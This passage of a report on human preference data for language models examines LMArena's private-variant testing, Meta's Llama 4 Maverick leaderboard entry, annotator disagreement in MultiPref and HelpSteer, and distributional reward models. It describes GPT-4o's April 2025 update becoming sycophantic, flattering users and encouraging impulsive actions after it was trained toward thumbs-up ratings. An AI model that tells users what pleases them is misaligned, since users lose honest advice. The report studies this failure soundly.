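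On Arena's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a battle, so a 13-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of battles. That small advantage can move a model up a few places where scores are close together. Singh and colleagues entered the same small Cohere model twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

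Real variants usually differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure that Singh and colleagues use as an example. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 variants will appear about 42 points above the average one. About 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck. The developer has then mostly succeeded in finding a model that Arena's voters prefer, though whether it is a better model depends on why they prefer it.

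### More variants, more training data

Testing private variants also gives developers more data. A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends to that model, though not the votes. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers can also ask Arena for a sample of battles involving their models, with the votes included. Cohere received 43,729 battles this way.

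Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena also shows some models much more often than others. On 28 February 2025, GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles the script collected, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI appeared in more than 3.5% of battles on any day. Daily samples this small give imprecise rates, but sampling error can't explain a tenfold difference.

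Visitors often repeat old prompts, so a developer with a large store of recent ones has already seen some of the questions its models will be asked. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To estimate how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three were trained for the same number of steps, but 0%, 30% or 70% of their examples came from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's usual instruction data. They tested the versions on Arena-Hard, the set of difficult Arena prompts that Amazon also used for Rufus-Air. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

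| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam results barely changed. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts come from the same site as the added training data, so a model trained on Arena battles has already seen similar questions. The result therefore measures how well the model fits Arena's prompts, and the model could have improved on them without becoming more useful to a lawyer or nurse who never visits the site.

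MMLU is a weak test of whether the improvement carried over, because a model can get better at conversation without learning new facts. Open-ended prompts collected elsewhere would have been a better test. The experiment also used supervised training rather than preference tuning, so the model learned to imitate example answers. It shows that training on Arena's prompts and answers helps a model do well on similar prompts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of training on the votes.

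### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the findings. Singh and colleagues had described private testing as an "unstated policy", but Arena pointed to the rules it had published in March 2024. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, had quoted the passage on anonymous testing that April. The passage disclosed that developers could test "their unreleased models anonymously", but not that one company might enter dozens of variants and release only one.

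Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew about the option, since they found no private models from academic labs. But those labs also release fewer models, which could also explain the absence.

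The disagreement over data was partly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. Adding the two kinds of open model in the revised paper gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

The argument about inflated scores was more substantial. Singh and colleagues first reported a gain of about 100 points from private testing, then revised it to about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena objects in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the gain depends almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ in quality. When Arena simulated 50 identical variants, the best gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. Arena is right that the rest of the gain comes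 from choosing a model that voters like better.

Arena added that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the chosen variant's score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the excess in the pooled score to about 6 points. Arena also noted that the confidence intervals of Cohere's two identical entries overlapped. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the higher of two scores still benefits from ordinary noise.

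Arena said that the training experiment could not show what would happen on the live site because it used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test that ranks ordinary models correctly may overrate a model trained on similar prompts, so the size of the gain on the real leaderboard remains unknown.

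These points stem from a disagreement about what a leaderboard is for. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena wrote that if private testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues saw a risk that developers would learn to please one site's visitors and neglect everyone else.

Arena did change its rules, though it didn't adopt the main proposals. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* set out new commitments for the middle of 2025, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gives the rules as of April 2026:

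| What Singh and colleagues asked for | What Arena did |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Still shares them only with the developer |
| Limit variants, for example to three at a time | States openly that several are allowed, with no fixed limit |
| List every retired model | Has kept a public list since June 2025 |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Has no such rule |
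| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually samples public models equally, with exceptions for new and leading ones |

Arena also now labels the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It first planned to do this only for developers who tested more than ten models in parallel. Readers can see from the label that a score may be partly luck, and new votes gradually correct lucky scores. Developers still benefit from testing many variants and choosing the one that best suits Arena's voters.

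In mid-2025 Arena promised to publish every vote behind the leaderboard, though not necessarily the text of the conversations. In its 2026 rules, Arena promises only "portions of our data" and says it shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

### Llama 4 Maverick: one model tested, another released

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a score of 1417 on Arena to advertise Maverick's value for money. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the same sentence of the announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

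Meta had disclosed that the model on Arena differed from the downloadable one, though few readers would have grasped why this mattered. Users noticed that the downloaded model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental version on Arena. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder (2025), that version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

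In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have been clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the downloadable version to its site. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked 32nd, below several older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

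Luck can hardly explain the gap of thirty places between the two Mavericks. Choosing the best of 27 equal variants adds about 13 points, and Cohere's identical entries scored 17 points apart with only four models between them. Voters must have found the two Mavericks quite different. The difference in style probably contributed, since the experimental version's rank fell when Arena later adjusted for tone. But Meta didn't publish how it had customised the model, so nobody can say how many places it gained from using emojis.

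Voters preferred the experimental model's answers, and 1417 was a fair estimate of how much they liked it. Meta's use of that score to promote a model that hadn't earned it was misleading. The votes also show that a company could win over many Arena visitors with a version of its model that it did not then offer for download.

Under Arena's 2026 rules, a developer that offers a model on Arena before release and wants a public score at launch must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Developers may still tune a model to voters' tastes, provided they release that same model.

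### GPT-4o: users' approval as a reward

OpenAI's trouble that month came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave while using ChatGPT, not from Arena's votes. Unlike Arena voters, these users rated a single answer with no alternative beside it. Their ratings recorded whether they liked that answer, but not whether they would have preferred a franker one.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

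OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this without anyone touching the old one. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are

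frank answer: 0.8 + 0.5w
flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.9w

The frank answer scores higher overall when w is below 0.75. Above 0.75, training makes the flattering answer more likely, even though the primary signal still scores the frank one higher. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. To measure the effect of the thumbs data alone, someone would have to repeat the training without it, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

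Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test against the old model, and the small number of users who got the new one seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched the update.

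The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the model. The new reward signal had already trained the model to win thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well. Anthropic had avoided this problem in its 2022 experiment by checking one reward model against another trained on separate data, but that check would also have missed flattery if the people who supplied both datasets enjoyed it.

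User votes were partly responsible here. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may welcome encouragement at first and regret it a month later. A thumbs-up records only the initial reaction, and more votes of the same kind would have confirmed that reaction without capturing the regret.

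OpenAI itself decided to give that feedback so much influence and to overrule the expert testers. The company kept using user feedback but promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before launches and add a trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would hold back future models over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

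## MultiPref: four annotators on every pair

An Arena vote or a thumbs-up in ChatGPT records one person's reaction, so neither shows whether a second person would have reacted differently to the same answer. In MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, four people judge every pair of responses, two classed as experts and two ordinary crowdworkers.

### Who judges what

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, or about two pairs per prompt, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots, and some come from the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF in which annotators tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Unlike Arena's voters, MultiPref's annotators judge answers to other people's questions and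 have to guess what those people wanted.

Each annotator says which response is more helpful, which is more truthful and which is more harmless, and then which is better overall. They also mark whether their preference is clear or slight, and give reasons for it. They may call the pair a tie, and do so in about 26% of overall judgements.

The annotators are fluent in English and came through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for online studies. Kaufmann and colleagues report 227 annotators, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 189 in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of why annotators disagree. By either count, the average annotator judged roughly 200 pairs.

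MultiPref defines an expert as someone with a graduate degree in the domain of the prompt. This definition makes sense for a question about quantum mechanics, but it is hard to apply to a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.

### What four votes reveal about a split

Four labels are far better than one for detecting disagreement, but they give little information about how opinion on a particular pair divides. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and four people chosen at random vote without ties. All four choose A with probability 0.7⁴, or 24.0%, and all four choose B with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so they are unanimous about 25% of the time. If opinion is evenly split, they are still unanimous 12.5% of the time.

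| Share of people who prefer A | All four agree | Three against one | Two against two | At least three choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 60% | 15.5% | 49.9% | 34.6% | 17.9% |
| 70% | 24.8% | 48.7% | 26.5% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 41.1% | 43.5% | 15.4% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The first two rows are almost the same except in the last column, so four votes can hardly distinguish an even split from a 60% majority. If every possible split of opinion was equally likely beforehand, a two-two vote leaves a 90% chance that between 19% and 81% of people prefer A. A unanimous vote for A is more informative, but it still leaves a 5% chance that fewer than 55% of people prefer A.

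Some researchers still use these small samples as estimates. For each pair, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes the fraction of annotators who chose each response, excluding ties. With four labels and no ties, that fraction can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The errors matter less when researchers average over thousands of pairs, so MultiPref is much better suited to studying kinds of pairs than individual pairs.

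### How often the annotators diverge

Zhang and colleagues call a pair's preferences diverging when annotators choose different responses and at least one of them has a clear preference. For example, a pair counts as diverging if one annotator clearly prefers A, another slightly prefers A, a third sees a tie and the fourth slightly prefers B. It would not count if the first annotator's preference were also slight.

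By this definition, about 39% of MultiPref's pairs have diverging preferences. In 11% of all pairs, annotators clearly preferred opposite responses.

For comparison, the study used HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses one at a time, giving separate scores on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people rated each sample, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness.

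Zhang and colleagues turned these ratings into preferences by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's. They treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a clear one. About 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs then had diverging preferences, and in 15%, annotators clearly preferred opposite responses.

Agreement was low in both datasets, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Quadratic weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point disagreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The weighting makes these values hard to compare with the unweighted kappas for Arena or the early contractor datasets.

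The datasets differ in ways that could explain the gap between 39% and 24% without MultiPref's annotators being more prone to disagree. HelpSteer2 averaged only 3.41 annotators per sample, against MultiPref's four, and fewer annotators means fewer chances for dissent. If 70% of people prefer A, three annotators will fail to be unanimous 63% of the time, and four will fail 75% of the time. The prompts differ as well. NVIDIA told its annotators to flag unsafe content, while MultiPref includes deliberately adversarial prompts. A difference between two ratings is also not quite the same as a direct choice, since a person can give both responses a 3 and still prefer one.

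### How filtering produces agreement

The original release of HelpSteer2 showed far less of this disagreement. The first helpfulness ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.465. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, then clarified the instructions, kept the three closest ratings for each sample and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. This raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which ratings still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. In total, the filtering removed about half of all annotations.

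Some of the discarded annotations were surely careless, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that differences can also come from subjective tastes. Their filter could not distinguish carelessness from taste. *Diverging Preferences* went back to the individual annotations, including those on the disputed pairs.

NVIDIA's annotators had also compared the responses directly, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers filtered these labels. If four people answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the researchers kept the three closest labels, −1, 2 and 3, then dropped the pair because these still spanned four points.

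They also dropped pairs whose three labels averaged roughly zero. Two slight preferences for the first response and one for the second average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so a pair could be dropped despite a two-to-one majority. This filter removed about 22% of the pairs that had survived the first one. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second.

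Those last two figures measure how well the filter worked. If three people chose by tossing coins, they would agree unanimously on a quarter of all pairs, and a dataset of only those pairs would have a kappa of 1. A high kappa after filtering is therefore not evidence that people agree, though it is useful to a developer who wants clean training examples.

For the next version, NVIDIA recruited separate groups of annotators for science, code and languages other than English (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). The company had removed prompts that needed programming or foreign-language skills from HelpSteer2, because its annotators weren't expected to have them. Now science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and language annotators had to be fluent in the languages they judged. More than 6,400 people in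 77 countries and regions took part.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the release | 10,461 | 10,681 | 40,476 |
| Annotators | 189 or 227 | About 1,000 | More than 6,400 |
| Labels collected per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Role of experts | Two of the four on every pair | None | Judge science, code and other languages |
| Strongly disputed pairs | Kept | Removed | Removed |

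The new recruitment also moved much of the work out of the United States. Americans made up 57% of the annotators for general prompts but 25% for code, where Indians made up 20% and Egyptians 15%. For other languages, the largest group was from China, at 13%.

HelpSteer3-Preference reached a weighted kappa of 0.890. Wang and colleagues attribute this to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and disputed pairs, so the specialists' contribution cannot be determined from this figure. They took large disagreements as a sign that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important.

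The dataset also gives a reason to be careful with stated strength of preference. Scale AI's annotators, who handled general, science and code prompts, most often chose a firm "better" for one response. Annotators for other languages worked for a different company, Translated, and their combined labels clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its workers, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. The prompts in other languages were also older and perhaps easier, which could have made the responses more alike.

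### What the annotators disagree about

To find out why preferences diverge, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check their agreement, and kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

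| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt can be read in more than one way | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
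| Both refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, annotators disagreed about two responses to the question about necklaces, one a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider and the other a 53-word answer saying that it depends on the person. Longer answers win more often in Arena's votes, but many people may still prefer shorter ones.

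In other cases, the two responses interpret the prompt differently. One prompt in HelpSteer2 told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other showed a command prompt, as though waiting for a query. Both did what the prompt asked, and only the person who wrote it could say which they had in mind.

Disputes about refusals are much more common in MultiPref. When someone asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response said there were none and the other offered a list. Annotators also disagreed over two responses that both rejected the premise of a question, one more bluntly than the other. HelpSteer2 had no disputes of this last kind in the sample, probably more because its prompts didn't call for refusals than because of its annotators.

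Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator mistakes. The table partly supports this, since errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. But with samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a figure of 20% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

A larger difficulty is that the researchers had to infer the causes of disagreement from the disputed pairs. Responses often differ in length even when everyone agrees on which is better, so showing that length causes disagreement would also require counting how often it differs on undisputed pairs. The table doesn't include that comparison, so it is better evidence of what people could reasonably have disagreed about than of why they disagreed.

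### Noise or taste

A dissenting label may come from someone with different tastes or from someone who was tired, misread a response or barely cared. Checking whether annotators' judgements are consistent is one way to look for carelessness. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, did this with MultiPref's separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Under their rule, a response wins if it is at least as good as the other on all three and better on at least one.

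They tested the rule on 2,707 judgements by 80 annotators. Applied to an annotator's own three answers, it predicted the wrong overall winner 16 times (0.6%). When they replaced those answers with the average of the other three annotators' answers, it was wrong 780 times (28.8%). Using a single other annotator's answers gave about the same gap, so averaging does not explain it.

So the annotators were not clicking at random. They disagreed about how to weigh truthfulness against helpfulness, and often about which response was more truthful or more helpful. But an annotator who has already picked a winner may fill in the three separate answers to match, which would make even a hasty choice look consistent.

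A stricter check is to ask the same person again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. The prompts were their own past questions to ChatGPT, and only one response in each pair drew on stored information about the person. They preferred the same response again in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%).

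With so few people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The overall level is more striking, because these people were judging answers to their own questions and still often failed to repeat themselves. A rough calculation shows how much disagreement this could create. Suppose four people have exactly the same taste, and each reports it correctly with probability q. The same person's two reports then match with probability

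q² + (1 − q)²

A match rate of 73.9% requires a q of about 0.85. Four people with that q would be unanimous 51% of the time (0.85⁴, plus a tiny chance that all four are wrong). At the match rate for slight preferences, q is about 0.71 and they would be unanimous 26% of the time. People with identical tastes could therefore produce split votes on half of all pairs or more.

This overstates the noise, since some people who did not repeat their preference may have switched to the "about the same" option instead of reversing their choice. The task was also quite different from MultiPref's. Even so, a 39% rate of diverging preferences does not by itself show that people's tastes differ.

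Inconsistency may well be common elsewhere. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares scores that the same person gave to similar prompts and responses in PRISM. For the typical annotator, the scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these comparisons. Some of those differences may have been justified, since the responses were similar but not identical.

MultiPref identifies each annotator, and most of them judged many pairs, so researchers can look for patterns in one person's choices. These patterns can help tell personal taste from careless mistakes without having anyone judge the same pair twice. Someone who dislikes long answers should keep choosing short ones, while careless mistakes should follow no pattern. Arena's data rarely contain enough votes from one person for this analysis.

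Agreement among annotators also seems to be a better guide to strength of preference than their own "clear" and "slight" labels. Kaufmann and colleagues scored each pair by counting a clear preference for the chosen response as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracting preferences for the other response on the same scale, and dividing by four. They then trained reward models to learn both which response won and which preferences were stronger. Using this score raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on other data, by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley–Terry method. Using the annotators' labels raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The comparison is not quite even, because the method could not use those labels for about a third of the pairs.

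Like the Bradley–Terry formula, their score does not distinguish firm disagreement from indifference. It is zero both when the four annotators split into two firm camps and when they all declare a tie. MultiPref's individual labels show which of the two happened.

### Experts, crowdworkers and everyone else

Because two experts and two crowdworkers judge every pair, researchers can study whether expertise changes what people prefer. HelpSteer3 can't be used to study this because only specialists in a subject judge its pairs. Each MultiPref pair allows six comparisons between annotators: one between the two experts, one between the two crowdworkers and four between an expert and a crowdworker. If the two groups have different preferences, average agreement should be lower across the four mixed comparisons than across the other two.

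The effect is small, however. Leaving ties aside, the expected shortfall on a pair is the square of the difference between the share of experts and the share of crowdworkers who prefer A. If 80% of experts and 50% of crowdworkers prefer A, mixed agreement is 9 percentage points lower, but with shares of 60% and 50% it is only 1 point lower. Detecting a 1-point difference would take thousands of pairs, which MultiPref has. Testing whether one group rewards a particular trait, such as length, is more sensitive.

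Even a clear difference would not prove that expertise caused it. People with graduate degrees may also be older or richer than other crowdworkers, or more used to reading long texts. Kaufmann and colleagues do not list age, sex, religion or country for MultiPref's annotators. The data can show that the four people who judged a refusal disagreed, but not whether opinions of it differed by religion or age.

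MultiPref's totals also don't estimate how a whole population would divide, because experts supply half of the labels whatever their share of the public. In the example above, where 80% of experts and 50% of crowdworkers prefer A, MultiPref would show 65% support for A. In a country where 15% of adults had such degrees, and where graduates and everyone else chose as these two groups did, support would be 54.5%. Researchers could correct for education by reweighting the two groups, but not for differences that MultiPref doesn't record or for the absence of people who speak no English and don't use Prolific.

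## What is lost when several opinions become one label

Developers who have several labels for a pair usually keep only the majority's choice before training a reward model. A pair on which annotators split three to one then looks the same as a unanimous one. Keeping every label solves only part of the problem, because the Bradley–Terry model still gives a response the same score for every user.

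### Two populations with the same votes

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary populations that rank the same six models. One has two camps with opposite rankings, and the other has ten small groups with mixed tastes.

| Population | Share of people | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 60% | ABCDEF |
| | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Ten groups | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

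The six models make 15 pairs. In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pair with 60% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry fit uses only these results. If n people vote on a pair and a share w of them choose the first model, the pair adds

−n × [w × log P + (1 − w) × log(1 − P)]

to the loss, where P is the first model's chance of winning according to the scores. Since w is 0.6 for every pair in both populations, any set of scores has the same loss in both, and the best scores are therefore the same too. More votes would only measure the same 60% more precisely.

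The fit ranks the models from A to F in both cases. If every pair is compared equally often, its scores imply that A has about a 53% chance of beating B and a 66% chance of beating F, but the true chance is 60% for both.

If people try the top three models in this ranking, A, B and C, everyone in the ten-group population will try their favourite. In the two-camp population, 40% of people will try the three models they like least, while their favourite is ranked last. A reward model can cause the same problem. If a developer trained a chatbot to answer like A, 40% of the two-camp population would get the answers they like least, compared with 20% of the ten-group population.

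The difference does show up when the same person votes more than once. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the two-camp population, but only half do in the ten-group population. To see this, researchers need records that link several votes to one person, and Arena's log rarely contains them.

### A fairness test for leaderboards

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test called local stability from the theory of committee elections. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The test is meant to prevent a group large enough to deserve one of the k places from finding them all filled with models it likes less than one left off the list.

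In the two-camp population, 40% of people prefer F to all of A, B and C, so the top three fails, because the limit for a list of three is a third. The top four and top five fail by more because their limits are lower, at 25% and 20%. A ranking with A first and F second would pass at every length. In the ten-group population, the original top three passes because nobody prefers an outside model to all three.

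To test Arena's ranking method, Haghtalab and colleagues needed complete rankings from individual users. The public votes do not contain these, so they simulated them using the release of 140,000 comparisons. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and created a cluster of simulated users for each category. Users in a cluster ranked the models roughly as voters in that category had, with some random variation.

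When users within a cluster varied little, the top four and top five of the Bradley–Terry ranking both failed the test. With moderate variation, only the top five failed. With high variation, every list passed because no large groups still shared a taste. The researchers' own ranking method passed at all three levels of variation.

The simulation assumes that people who ask about the same topic, such as code, have similar tastes. It shows that preferences differ enough between topics for the current method to fail the test, but not that the method has excluded any real group of voters. The alternative method also uses earlier votes to choose which models each user compares, so Arena could not simply apply it to its existing votes.

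### Majority labels and full labels

Training on every annotator's label should, in principle, preserve some of the lost information. If annotators split three to one on a pair, the loss over their four labels is lowest when the reward model gives the majority's choice a 75% chance of being preferred. Training on a single majority label pushes that chance towards 100%, however the annotators split.

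Majority labels overstate how much people agree, and adding annotators makes this worse. Suppose 70% of people prefer a certain kind of response. One randomly chosen person will favour it 70% of the time, a majority of three 78% and a majority of five 84%. A reward model trained on majority labels learns the inflated figure. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) derives this effect mathematically. It also predicts that training on all the labels will give accurate probabilities, provided the model can represent people's actual preferences.

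In their study of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 new pairs from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, so 50% would mean it scored both responses in every pair equally.

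| Annotators' opinion of the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging preferences | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Clear preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

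On MultiPref, the models were about as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and slightly more so when annotators had clear preferences on both sides. Training on all the labels lowered every figure, but the models were still about as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the models were a little less decisive on disputed pairs, by three or four points. The last row is based on only 74 and 69 pairs, so a gap of a few points there is weak evidence of a real difference.

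The theory and the experiment are compatible. A reward model can fit the 75% for a pair in its training data, but to avoid a large score gap on a new disputed pair, it has to predict the disagreement from the text alone. Disputed responses often differ in length or format. If a model has learned that people prefer longer answers on average, it may score a long and a short answer far apart even when many people would choose the short one. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

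Keeping all the labels also made little difference to how often the models predicted an annotator's choice. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

### Giving each response a range of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, to reflect how differently people might judge it. This lets it distinguish indifference from firm disagreement, which a single score per response cannot do.

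In the main version that Zhang and colleagues built, the model outputs two numbers for each response, an average score μ and a spread σ. Together they describe a bell curve. The difference between responses A and B then follows a bell curve too, with an average of μ_A − μ_B and a spread of

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The ρ term is there because people judge similar responses in similar ways. During training, ρ is larger when more annotators called the pair a tie.

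The next step turns this curve into predicted labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators giving that label. Training adjusts μ and σ until these shares fit the annotators' actual labels as closely as possible.

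Suppose two pairs both have an average difference of zero, but the spread of the difference is 0.4 in the first pair and 2 in the second.

| Predicted label | Spread of 0.4 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefer A | Almost 0% | 23% |
| Slightly prefer A | 11% | 17% |
| Tie | 79% | 20% |
| Slightly prefer B | 11% | 17% |
| Clearly prefer B | Almost 0% | 23% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give A a 50% chance of being preferred in both pairs, while the distributional model predicts indifference in one and a serious dispute in the other. Zhang and colleagues compared the gap between the two averages with the spreads, and took a small gap with large spreads as a sign that annotators will disagree.

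A model trained for HelpSteer2 predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It flags a dispute when ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely.

The detection score is how often a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. For models that give each response a single score, a small difference between the two scores counts as a sign of a dispute.

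| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
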